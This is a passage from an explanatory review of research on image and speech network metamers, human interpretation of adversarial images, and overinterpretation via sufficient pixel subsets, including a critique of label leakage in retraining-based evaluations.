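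Feather and colleagues tested metamers from five standard image networks on 22 people, then metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets on 21 people. For all ten networks, people recognised most metamers from the early stages, which still resembled the original photographs, but did worse at each later stage and were close to guessing by the last. The networks continued to label the metamers correctly, as the method ensures. People's wrong answers to late-stage metamers followed no consistent pattern, which suggests that these static-like images did not resemble any particular object.

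Guessing was less likely to succeed in the speech experiment. Twenty people heard two-second clips and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words, so a guess would be right about 0.13% of the time. Both networks first convert sound into a picture of its frequencies over time, much as the inner ear does. People's recognition again fell sharply for metamers from the late stages, which sounded like noise.

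Four networks trained without labels, by learning to treat different crops of the same photograph as similar, also produced late-stage metamers that people could not recognise, so labels were not the cause of this failure. A preference for texture was not the cause either. Training on repainted pictures made networks follow shape in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, but the metamers of networks trained this way were no easier to recognise. A network can therefore become more like people on one test without becoming more like them on another.

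### Changes that make metamers easier to recognise

Adversarial training did the most to make metamers recognisable to people. It involves generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to give each one the original image's label. Every adversarially trained image network that Feather and colleagues tried had more recognisable metamers than its standard counterpart. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. People still recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural images, and having only 16 answers to choose from raised their scores.

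The data do not support the idea that metamers become recognisable because the network resists adversarial examples. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant, but one had much more recognisable metamers, though mainly at the intermediate stages. That version smoothed its internal signals before reducing their resolution, so that fine detail could not turn into false coarse patterns. The other had a first stage modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex.

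How bad the mismatch looks also depends on how researchers search for matching images. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, compared three search methods. One only matched the activations, as Feather and colleagues do. Another also favoured smooth, natural-looking images, and a third favoured images that looked as different as possible from the original. They then used an automatic measure of visual similarity to find how often the resulting image was closer to the original than to the noise the search had started from.

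| Network | Match only | Match and look natural | Match and look different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 51% | 46% | 14% |

Every network has a vast number of matching images, and each search method finds a different sample of them. For almost every network, Nanda and colleagues could find some that looked nothing like the original. A single strange metamer is therefore weak evidence that one network is less like people than another. A fair comparison uses the same search for both networks, and Nanda and colleagues recommend the search that only matches activations.

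The results also depend on who makes the comparison. When human participants did it on images from the first method, they judged 99.5% of those from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 to be closer to the original. This is easier than recognising what an image shows, because an image can look more like a bear photograph than like random noise without looking enough like a bear for someone to name it. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that people can't fully recognise such metamers.

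Evidence about larger vision models is thinner. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarial training brought versions of CLIP and DINO, two widely used families of image models, closer to human perception of how similar images are. This does not show whether people can recognise the models' metamers. The networks in the human metamer experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores do not measure the vision systems in use at the end of 2026.

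### Other networks fail too

Feather and colleagues showed metamers made for one network to other networks that do the same task. Like people, the other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of the image networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised, and the same was true for speech.

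The researchers conclude that many of these invariances are idiosyncratic, meaning peculiar to one network. If the bear static contained a subtle but real sign of bears that people overlook, we would expect other good bear classifiers to detect it at least sometimes. Their failure is evidence against the idea that late-stage metamers contain hidden patterns found in nature. It is also evidence against the idea that the static contains a shortcut from the training photographs, because other networks trained on the same photographs would probably have learned that too. Metamers differ in this way from the patterned images of Nguyen and colleagues, which other networks often labelled the same way as the original network.

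If metamers are hard to recognise because of the peculiarities of single networks, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) by adjusting each image for a few steps on one network, then on the next, in rotation. With a group of four convolutional networks, metamers made from late layers stayed recognisable to networks outside the group. The paper reports an average accuracy of about 42% for late-stage metamers, compared with below 20% in most of its previous experiments.

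The gain did not fully extend to vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and compare all the patches with one another. Groups of ordinary transformers produced metamers that were neither natural-looking nor easy to recognise. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks still often mislabelled. Lukas and colleagues tested recognition with other networks and automatic image measures rather than people, so their description of some metamers as "human-like" is less well supported than their results on other networks. Matching four networks also constrains an image more than matching one, which would bring it closer to the original even if none of the networks had peculiarities.

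People might also have idiosyncratic invariances. Nobody can check this directly, because making a metamer requires access to all the activations at some stage of processing, which no one can record from a brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design greatly reduced the idiosyncratic invariances of their networks, so a system that recognises things need not have them. This is a good reason to think they are avoidable, but it does not show that human brains avoid them.

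### Metamers without pictures

Xu and colleagues extended the method to graph neural networks, which work on items joined by links, such as scientific papers that cite one another. The network assigns each item to a category using the item's list of features and those of its neighbours. The researchers kept the links fixed and searched for new features that produced the same activations.

They found that the networks were largely invariant to changes in the features, but much less so to changes in the links. On Cora, a standard collection of this kind, one common network gave 96.4% of the items the same label as before, although the new features were only 11.4% similar to the old ones (100% would mean the same proportions throughout). When they kept the features and altered the links, they found no metamers. Even with links almost identical to the originals, only about 80% of the labels stayed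 the same.

No people took part, and the similarity score stood in for human judgement. It is a weak substitute because two papers on the same subject may share few words.

In another of their experiments, networks trained on metamers made for the same or other networks were still right on 71% to 78% of real test items, compared with 76% to 78% after training on the original features. This suggests that the metamers carried usable information about the categories, even though they looked little like real data by the similarity score. The experiment used PubMed, where metamers kept more of the original features than on most of the other collections, so we can't assume that training on late-stage image static would work as well.

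### From static to photographs

With a late-stage metamer, the rest of the network receives nearly the same numbers for the static as for the photograph, so its answer cannot depend on the differences people see between them. The network can therefore answer "bear" without a visible outline of a bear. To that extent, step 3 of the argument is right that the network's criterion differs from ours.

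However, we cannot tell from the metamer what the criterion is, or whether it ever gives a different answer from ours on a photograph. Suppose natural inputs are pairs of equal numbers, such as (2, 2) or (5, 5), and the right answer is "yes" when the first number is at least 5. A network that answers "yes" when the sum is at least 10 will be right on every natural input, but it will also have metamers. The pair (1, 9) has the same sum as (5, 5), so the network answers "yes" when it should answer "no". As with the bear static, this error matters only if the network encounters such inputs in use.

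Human vision also discards information. A screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light, and people cannot tell the mixture from pure yellow light, although an instrument that measures wavelengths can. Stimuli that differ physically but look the same are called metamers. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) describes a system for making metamers of whole scenes, which generates images from the details at the points where a person looks and blurred information from elsewhere. Whether an invariance is a fault depends on the task. We don't conclude that people who cannot tell the two yellows apart have failed to learn colours, because we don't ordinarily use colour words to distinguish light sources by wavelength.

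Networks and people may also differ here because they have different tasks. A network trained only to name objects gets no reward for preserving anything else about the picture. People use the same eyes to name a bear, judge its distance and notice which way it is facing. Feather and colleagues suggest that brains may keep such information separate instead of discarding it. A person could then give the same name to many different views without responding identically to all of them.

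Their study also includes a more direct test of step 4, the claim that networks with strange features will fail on new kinds of data. Across 26 image networks, those with more recognisable metamers did no better on unfamiliar images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, as they should have if unrecognisable metamers predicted such failures. The correlations on two standard benchmarks were −0.16 and −0.17, and neither was statistically significant. Training on much larger datasets is known to improve performance on unfamiliar images, yet the networks trained that way still had late-stage metamers that people could not recognise.

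This comparison of 26 networks is evidence against using the appearance of a network's metamers as a general test of whether the network will generalise. It cannot show how any one network will perform in a new hospital, and its two benchmarks cover only some of the ways data can change.

The verdict is different when someone may deliberately supply strange inputs. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a security camera that recognises faces. An attacker could hold up a pattern that the system accepts as an authorised face, and bystanders might not realise what was happening. The system's intended task includes rejecting anything an attacker might show it, so a confident match to a meaningless pattern is a failure at that task, however rare such patterns are in nature.

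## How to tell whether people can interpret an input

The second step of the bear static argument is that people find no sign of the category in the input. A researcher who calls an input "uninterpretable" could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| People cannot detect the feature | Show images that differ only in this feature and see whether people's answers differ |
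| People detect it but cannot name what it belongs to | Ask them to name the image unaided, then let them choose from a list |
| People cannot use it yet but could learn to | Let them practise, and tell them which answers were right |
| People see it but do not use it | Teach categories that this feature and another cue both predict, then make the two disagree |

The answers also depend on who is looking. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, gives the example of animals with an extra kind of colour-detecting cell in their eyes. A bird with such eyes may see a real colour difference in a patch of plumage that looks dull to most people.

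### Guessing the machine's label

Nguyen and colleagues described some of their images as unrecognisable to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this by asking people to guess the network's labels. In the first of eight experiments, 185 people saw 48 of the patterned images that AlexNet had confidently labelled. For each image, they chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other images. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and preferred it for 45 of the 48 images.

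Zhou and Firestone reported mostly how many people beat chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network:

| Images | Options | Agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned, with a random second label | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Patterned, with the network's own second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% |
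| Patterned, with all the labels at once | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface | 2 | 60% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions. In the 48-label task, about 90% of people beat chance, yet none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on even half the images. Dujmović and colleagues show how easy it was to count as beating chance. Someone who guesses blindly on 48 images with 48 labels has a 37.2% chance of exactly one match and a 26.4% chance of two or more. The scoring counted everyone with two or more matches and half of those with one, so a group of blindfolded people would score

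26.4% + 37.2% / 2 = 45%.

People agreed with the network 10% of the time, well above the 2% expected by chance, but this agreement came from only some of the images. A few, such as one labelled "chain-link fence", looked like their category. On 21 of the 48 images, people agreed with the network no more often than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colours and curves to rule out unlikely labels. They tested this by offering people four labels for each of ten images. One image, which AlexNet labelled a volcano, contains a bright orange curve, so the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, agreement was 49.8%, about what people would score if they always ruled out two labels and guessed between the other two. The similar labels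 made the test hard, but AlexNet also had all of them available and was over 99% confident in the labels it chose.

Another test used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. The design made disagreement between people and networks more likely, because the researchers removed images that looked like their category and used other people's suggestions to choose the wrong labels. Even so, the participants agreed with one another more than with the networks, so they saw something in the images.

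The two teams got different results for static. Zhou and Firestone showed people eight static images at once, with a category name and five photographs of that category, and people matched every image to its label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone noticed that these images often have a small object-like patch near the middle. Dujmović and colleagues made new static images by a different method and showed them to 200 people, three images at a time. Agreement was at chance, and no image did significantly better. Whether people can interpret a static image therefore depends on how it was made.

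Zhou and Firestone found that accuracy on their static images rose over the eight trials, and they take this as a sign that people could learn to read such images. But the same eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so people could also have improved by ruling out images they had already matched. A test of learning would need to show people new images after they had practised.

### What a forced choice measures

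Most classifiers have to pick a label from a list, so "bagel" may mean only that the image is more like a bagel than like anything else on the list. Zhou and Firestone compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog. People can say the cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, but a classifier has no separate label for "looks like a dog".

Its confidence doesn't make the distinction either. With two categories that score s₁ and s₂, the usual formula for confidence in the first is

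e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂).

Scores of 10 and 5 give a confidence of 99.3%, and so do scores of 1 and −4. Confidence depends only on the gap between the scores, so it can be just as high when both categories score poorly.

Zhou and Firestone point out that the same kind of formula could turn modest agreement among people into high confidence. Suppose 100 people each choose a label for an image, and 30 choose one label while 10 choose each of seven others. If we use the counts as scores, the formula gives the leading label over 99.99% confidence. If we use the fractions 0.3 and 0.1 instead, it gives 15%. We therefore can't compare a network's 99% confidence directly with the share of people who choose a label.

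A forced choice puts people under the same constraint as the classifier, which makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes "people can interpret this" a much weaker claim. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants would have identified most of the images without seeing the possible labels. Someone who picks "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob may still believe that the picture shows nothing.

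### Changes that people do not notice

Some adversarial changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display. Zhou and Firestone argue that people miss these changes because of the limits of eyes and screens, so missing them is weak evidence about how people recognise objects.

Larger changes can affect people's answers. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to mislead ten networks, each with an added first layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. They changed pixels by up to 32 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, enough for people to notice but not enough to make a cat look like a dog to someone with time to look. 38 people saw the photographs for about 65 milliseconds each and chose between two animals or two vegetables.

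People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on photographs with the same alterations turned upside down, so the loss of image quality alone does not explain the effect. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues report what appears to be the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), and put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, people had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog, and more often than chance they chose the animal towards which the researchers had altered the picture.

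Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. A participant might see two versions of a photograph of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and be asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 brightness steps, people chose the version the networks predicted 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to make the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time. Because people answered differently when asked about the other category, they can't simply have been picking the more distorted picture.

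This is evidence that people detect something in these changes, but the effect is tiny. Someone who answered 100 such questions would get about 52 "right", which is within the range of 40 to 60 that guessing gives about 95% of the time. The effect is visible only across hundreds of people, and nobody in the experiment could have known from their own answers that they were detecting anything.

### Features that people see and do not use

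In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and networks to sort artificial figures into five categories. Each figure was made of coloured patches arranged in segments. Its overall shape indicated the category, and so did a second cue, such as the colour of one segment or the average size of the patches. All the cues were easy to see.

In one set of experiments, the shape was informative for only 80% of the training figures, while a second cue was informative for all of them. People relied on shape anyway. When the researchers scrambled the shape and left only the second cue (a segment's colour, a patch's position or the patch size), people scored between 18% and 24%, about the 20% expected from guessing. The networks came to rely almost entirely on the second cue. Even a network that had first learned to favour shape, by training on repainted photographs, switched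 to the second cue when it was more reliable.

The researchers then trained new groups with no useful shape at all:

| The only useful cue | People's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Position and colour of one patch | 17.5% |

Patch size is therefore a cue that people can learn but ignore when shape is available. People did not learn the segment or patch cues, even in a further experiment where Malhotra and colleagues told them what to look for, showed each figure for three seconds instead of one and offered a larger bonus. The network learned all four cues.

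Malhotra and colleagues suggest that working memory is the obstacle, because people had to compare several colours with what they remembered of earlier figures. A rule such as "a red segment means category 1" is easy to understand, but people may be unable to learn five such rules from 300 examples. A failure to learn is therefore limited evidence about a feature, since people could not use these cues even though they predicted the category perfectly.

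### Measuring what a viewer cannot tell apart

Feather and colleagues started from images that produced matching activations inside a network and asked people what they saw in them. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, start from a photograph and measure how much it must change before a person can tell the altered copy from the original. They use an adversarially trained network to choose the kind of change and the viewer's answers to set its size.

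In each trial, the viewer sees the photograph and the altered copy for 200 milliseconds each, in random order, then one of them again, and says which it was. After two correct answers in a row, the program makes the change smaller. After a mistake, it makes it larger. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the size settles where two correct answers in a row are as likely as not:

p² = 0.5, so p ≈ 70.7%.

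Kamao and colleagues use that 70.7% point as the viewer's threshold. They tested eight people with images at different distances from the centre of vision. The average threshold for changes based on the network's first layer was about 40% higher at 12 degrees from the centre than at 4 degrees. Position made little difference for changes based on the network's last stage before the output. The same person can therefore see a change in one part of the visual field and miss it in another.

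The method maps human metamers without brain recordings, but only along directions that a network supplies. It also measures a different kind of equivalence from the bear experiment. Kamao and colleagues note that some researchers call two images equivalent if people put them in the same category, and others only if people cannot tell them apart. Two photographs of different bears are equivalent only in the first sense.

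### Whether machines face a harder test

Buckner argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that common criticisms of neural networks, including that they are brittle and learn tricks instead of real solutions, contain a comparative bias, in which critics hold networks to a standard they don't apply to people. The studies above give this charge some support. People in Malhotra's experiments ignored a visible cue that was always right, and nobody concludes from this that people can't recognise objects. If a network had ignored the cue, critics might well have called it a defect.

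Testing people and networks under the same rules reduces the difference between them but doesn't eliminate it. In Veerabadran's experiments, both had to choose, and the networks' answers shifted far more. The objection that the comparison is unfair also doesn't help an engineer decide whether to use a network. A network that mislabels a scan has failed at its task, even if a tired doctor would have made the same mistake.

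Boge is more cautious than Buckner about crediting networks with concepts, but he uses a standard that an animal can meet. One of his examples is Alex, a parrot who could say whether objects he had never seen matched in colour or shape. Boge thinks networks have working substitutes for concepts, and that we can expose a substitute by altering the task slightly and looking for mistakes that a real concept would prevent. He adds that a substitute need not be worse than a concept. On this view, the evidence against a network has to be failure at a related task, so people's inability to interpret one of its inputs isn't enough.

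### A definition that names the test

For step 2, we can define the term as follows. An input is uninterpretable as category C, for a stated group of viewers and a stated test, if the rate at which they match it with C stays below a threshold chosen in advance. To compare tests with different numbers of options, let a be the rate at which viewers choose C and g the rate expected from guessing, and use

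r = (a − g) / (1 − g),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

For the ten images that Dujmović and colleagues used, r is 33% with random alternatives and 5% with similar ones. With a threshold of 20%, the images therefore count as interpretable only when the alternatives are random. The formula also treats every answer as either recognition or a blind guess, so people who can only rule out some labels will score above 0. A stricter test would include similar labels and a "none of these" option.

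The description of the test should also state the viewing time and any practice people had. For example, late-stage metamers from the standard networks in Feather's experiment are uninterpretable, on any reasonable threshold, to untrained people who see them for 300 milliseconds and choose from 16 categories. The experiment did not test whether people could interpret them after an hour's practice with feedback.

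## Small pixel patterns that are enough for a classifier

No camera would produce the bear static, so a network's response to it may tell us little about how the network handles photographs. Strange features found in photographs would better support step 3 of the argument, that the network relies on features other than those that make something a bear. In their study of overinterpretation, Carter and colleagues looked for such features by masking nearly all the pixels in real photographs and leaving the rest unchanged. Networks labelled what remained correctly and confidently, but people mostly could not say what it showed.

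### How to find a sufficient subset

The method comes from an earlier paper. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed explaining a model's answer by finding a sufficient input subset, a minimal part of the input that is enough for the same answer. Let x be an image, S a set of its pixels and x_S the image with every pixel outside S masked. Let f be the network's confidence in the category it chose for the whole image, and τ a threshold. Then S is a sufficient input subset if

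f(x_S) ≥ τ, and f(x_S′) < τ for every smaller set S′ inside S.

To mask a pixel, the researchers replace it with its average value across the dataset, which should give the network as little information as possible. There are far too many sets of pixels to try them all, so they use a procedure called backward selection:

1. Start with the whole image.
2. Try masking each remaining pixel in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss hurts the confidence least.
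3. Repeat until no pixels remain, keeping a record of the order.
4. Put the pixels back in reverse order, and stop when the confidence reaches τ.

For example, suppose a picture has four pixels and a network tells cats from dogs. Its score for "cat" starts at −1, and pixel A adds 3, B adds 2, C adds 1 and D subtracts 2. A masked pixel adds nothing. The confidence in "cat" is 1 / (1 + e^−score), and τ is 90%. Backward selection masks D first, then C, B and A:

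| Pixels left | Score | Confidence in "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3 | 95.3% |
| A, B, C | 5 | 99.3% |
| A, B | 4 | 98.2% |
| A | 2 | 88.1% |
| None | −1 | 26.9% |

When the procedure adds the pixels back, A alone gives less than 90% confidence, but A and B together reach it, so they form the sufficient subset. The network is more confident with these two pixels alone than with the whole picture because the procedure first removed the only evidence for a dog.

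In a real network, a pixel's effect depends on the other pixels, so backward selection can miss a smaller subset elsewhere in the image. It does guarantee that masking any one pixel in the subset it finds would lower the confidence below the threshold.

### Results on small photographs

Carter and colleagues applied the method to three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories. At a threshold of 99%, the average sufficient subset contained 2.2% to 2.5% of the image's pixels, or about 22 to 26.

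For their main experiment, they kept a fixed 5% of each image, the 51 or so pixels that backward selection would have masked last. They tested the original networks on these pixels. They also trained new networks on these pixels alone and tested them on test images reduced in the same way. For comparison, they trained other networks on 5% of pixels picked at random.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
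|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on whole images | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |
| Trained on whole images, tested on selected pixels | 92.48% | 94.76% | 93.27% |
| Trained and tested on selected pixels | 92.49% | 94.96% | 92.60% |
| Trained and tested on random pixels | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

The original networks lost almost no accuracy when they were given only the selected 5% of each image's pixels. On average, they were slightly more confident on these pixels than on the whole image, as in the cat example. On random pixels, they did no better than guessing (10%).

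Four people then classified 100 images that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. Their accuracy averaged 19.2% with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. People score roughly 94% on the whole images. On the scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect agreement, 19.2% is about 0.10, so the images showing 5% of the pixels count as uninterpretable under most thresholds, at least for people without practice. The gap between 19% and over 90% is far too large for the small number of participants to explain.

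The comparison still favours the networks, because each original network selected the pixels it saw. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but on the same pixels another copy of ResNet18 reached 25.8%, VGG16 27.5% and ResNet20 29.2%. The other three networks had not been trained on masked images either, and they did only somewhat better than the people, though this comparison is rough because the people saw pixels selected by earlier versions of all three networks.

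### Larger photographs

The procedure would need about four billion runs of the network for a single ImageNet picture, so Carter and colleagues used a faster version for these pictures. It uses the network's gradients (the rates at which its confidence changes with each pixel) to estimate, for all pixels at once, the effect of masking each one, and it masks 100 pixels at a time. Inception v3, an image network from the mid-2010s, needed on average 9.1% of the picture to reach 90% confidence.

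Many of these pixels lay outside the object. They traced the plate and table for a pizza, and included bamboo for a giant panda and sky for a traffic light. Carter and colleagues call these subsets nonsensical in appearance, but bamboo is an understandable cue for a panda once somebody points it out, as grass is for a cow.

A new Inception v3 trained only on the selected 10% of each picture reached 71.4% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way, compared with 77.2% for the original model on whole pictures. Carter and colleagues take this and the CIFAR-10 result as evidence that the small patterns are real statistical signals in the datasets, not just a symptom of overconfident networks.

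### How a choice of pixels can give away the answer

That inference has a gap, because the original network first classified the whole image and then kept the pixels that best supported its answer. The new network may therefore be learning to predict that answer from which pixels were kept.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, illustrate the problem with a medical case. Suppose a program shows a patient's height when the full record points to pneumonia, and the patient's hair colour when it points to a cold. Anyone who knows the rule can make the diagnosis from which fact appears, although neither height nor hair colour has anything to do with pneumonia. Puli and colleagues say that an explanation "encodes" the answer when

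P(y | x_S = a, the method chose S) ≠ P(y | x_S = a),

where y is the right answer and a stands for the values of the chosen pixels. In other words, knowing that the method chose these pixels tells us something about the answer that their values don't. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) builds its definition of label leakage on a similar idea.

One of their examples uses three coins. If coin C shows heads, the answer matches coin A 90% of the time. If C shows tails, the answer matches coin B 90% of the time. A method looks at C, then shows us only A or only B, whichever matters. Coin A by itself predicts the answer with an accuracy of

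0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%,

because half the time the answer has nothing to do with A. But if we know that the method always picks the coin that matters, we are right 90% of the time. The extra 20 points come from the choice, which depends on a coin we never see.

The choice of pixels can itself convey a lot about the answer. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined a method that trains one network to select pixels and another to classify from them. In an extreme case, the method reached 96% accuracy on handwritten digits from a single pixel per image. No single pixel can identify a digit that well, so the pixel's position must have served as a code for the answer. Carter's selecting networks weren't trained to communicate with another network, so we shouldn't expect their selections to encode the answer as efficiently. But a network trained on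 those selections could still learn any regularity in them.

Researchers met the same difficulty when they tested explanation methods by retraining. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced the best-known test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ROAR removes the pixels that a method ranks as most important, trains a new network on what remains and measures the drop in accuracy. Retraining lets the new network adapt to images with missing pixels. But *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that it also lets the network learn new cues, including the positions of those pixels.

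Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how informative those positions are. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, which show where the selected pixels were but not their colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. They express the problem with mutual information, written I(X; C), which measures how much X tells us about the category C. If M is the mask and x′ the masked image, then

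I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is everything a retrained network could learn. The first term on the right is the information the pixel values add to the mask, and the second is the information in the mask alone, which is the leak. The last term is the information the mask would still add for someone who had already seen the masked image. It is zero when the mask can be worked out from that image, and then nothing offsets the leak. This happens if every missing pixel is given the same fixed value, as Carter and colleagues did.

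Rong and colleagues used masks from gradient-based methods rather than backward selection, so we can't use their 80% to estimate how much information leaked in Carter's experiment. One could run a similar test by training a network on Carter's masks without the colours, but the overinterpretation paper does not report one.

### How much of the result is left

Carter's supplementary results contain strong evidence that the original networks' answers did leak. Carter and colleagues also trained networks of each design on pixels that a different design had selected:

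| Pixels selected by | Accuracy of a new ResNet20 | Accuracy of a new ResNet18 | Accuracy of a new VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

Accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels rather than which one learned from them. ResNet20 averages 92.52% when it trains on whole images, but it reached 94.88% with only the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 selected. The simplest explanation is that it learned ResNet18's answers from the selections. Carter and colleagues interpret the same results as evidence that the patterns are useful to any network architecture.

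To prevent leaks, they based backward selection on the category that the network predicted rather than the correct one, so it could not reveal the correct label of an image that the network had got wrong. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that a selection made this way cannot, on average, predict the true label better than the full input can. But such a selection still leaks the network's prediction, and it can make the predicted category look more likely than it is because it leaves out evidence for the alternatives.

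The results on corrupted images have the same weakness. On CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise and similar damage, a ResNet20 trained on whole images scored 69.4%. One trained on selected pixels scored 70.6% on selections from the damaged images. These scores don't show that the small patterns withstand damage as well as whole images do, because the original network selected the pixels after processing the damaged images. The new network could score about 70% just by recovering the original network's predictions.

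Random pixels avoid the problem, since no network's answer influences the choice. On CIFAR-10, random selection gives about 50%, so a scattered 5% of an image does hold a good deal of information about its category. On ImageNet, most of the result remains:

| Inception v3 on ImageNet | Right label comes first | Right label in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 77.2% | 93.5% |
| Trained and tested on a selected 10% | 71.4% | 83.7% |
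| Trained and tested on a random 10% | 64.5% | 85.4% |

But a classifier's success on random pixels is weak evidence that it uses strange features. A tenth of an Inception v3 picture is about 8,900 pixels, as many as in a complete 94 by 94 picture. Spread evenly, they form a coarse version of the scene that people might well recognise. Carter's human test used only selected pixels from CIFAR-10, so it did not measure whether people can recognise pictures from random ones.

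We want to measure how well the colours of the selected pixels predict the category without the leak. Jethani and colleagues suggest training a network on randomly masked images and then testing it on the selected pixels, so that it cannot learn the selector's code. This is not a complete safeguard, because Puli and colleagues prove that when a method may show only a few pixels, the test can still score one that encodes the answer above one that does not.

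The nearest figures from Carter's experiment are the 26% to 29% that other networks scored on one ResNet18's selected pixels without retraining. They scored 10% on random pixels, so the selected ones contained some information they could use. Never having seen masked images probably lowered their scores, but the selection may have raised them by leaving out evidence for other categories. The true figure could be well above 29%, but the 92% to 95% scored after retraining does not show that it is.

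### Whether the original network relies on those pixels

The leak does not affect the original networks' performance on selected pixels, because they were not trained on masked images and so could not learn a code. They give nearly the same answers when 95% of the image is missing. This shows that the remaining pixels are enough to produce the answer, but not that the networks depend on them when given the whole photograph.

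In the cat example, pixel D alone gives a score of −3, which means 95.3% confidence in "dog". The same picture therefore contains a sufficient subset for "cat" and another for "dog", although the network labels the whole picture a cat. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports this effect in a real network, a vision transformer. The researchers used the gradient version of the method to look for subsets that would produce randomly chosen labels, and found one for every image and label they tried, each with over 90% confidence. If a photograph of a dog contains pixels sufficient for "teapot", finding pixels sufficient for "dog" does little to explain why the network answered "dog".

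A photograph can also contain several subsets of pixels that are each enough for a model to give the right answer. In a 2018 paper, Carter and colleagues found three separate groups of words in one beer review, each enough by itself for a model to predict a good rating for aroma. With three such groups available, a model could probably lose one and still give the same answer.

The subset found depends partly on the search method. The pixels selected for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom edge of the image. Carter and colleagues traced this to how the procedure broke ties between pixels that made no difference. When they broke ties at random, the selected pixels moved towards the centre. With ResNet18, the gradient version of the search favoured the edges, although the original version did not. Carter and colleagues reply that all of these subsets are sufficient and that people cannot interpret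 any of them. That is a fair defence of the claim about sufficiency, but the subsets are still poor evidence of which parts of an image a network normally uses. The same caution applies to their finding that sufficient pixels in ImageNet pictures concentrate near the borders.

### Subset size as a warning sign

People did better when they saw more pixels, so Carter and colleagues treat a larger sufficient subset as a sign of less overinterpretation. Images that their networks classified correctly had larger sufficient subsets than misclassified ones, whether or not the images were corrupted. Two changes to the networks increased both subset size and accuracy on corrupted images.

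An ensemble of five ResNet18s, which averages the networks' outputs, scored 96.1% on normal images and 77.0% on corrupted ones, compared with 95.2% and 75.1% for a single network. Input dropout, which blanks out a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, lowered ResNet18's accuracy on normal images to 94.2% but raised it on corrupted images to 80.4%.

Neither result shows that larger subsets caused the improvement. A subset that is enough for one network is rarely enough for another, so an ensemble needs more pixels even if its members overinterpret as much as a single network does. Input dropout trains a network on damaged images, which could help it handle other kinds of damage regardless of how the subsets change.

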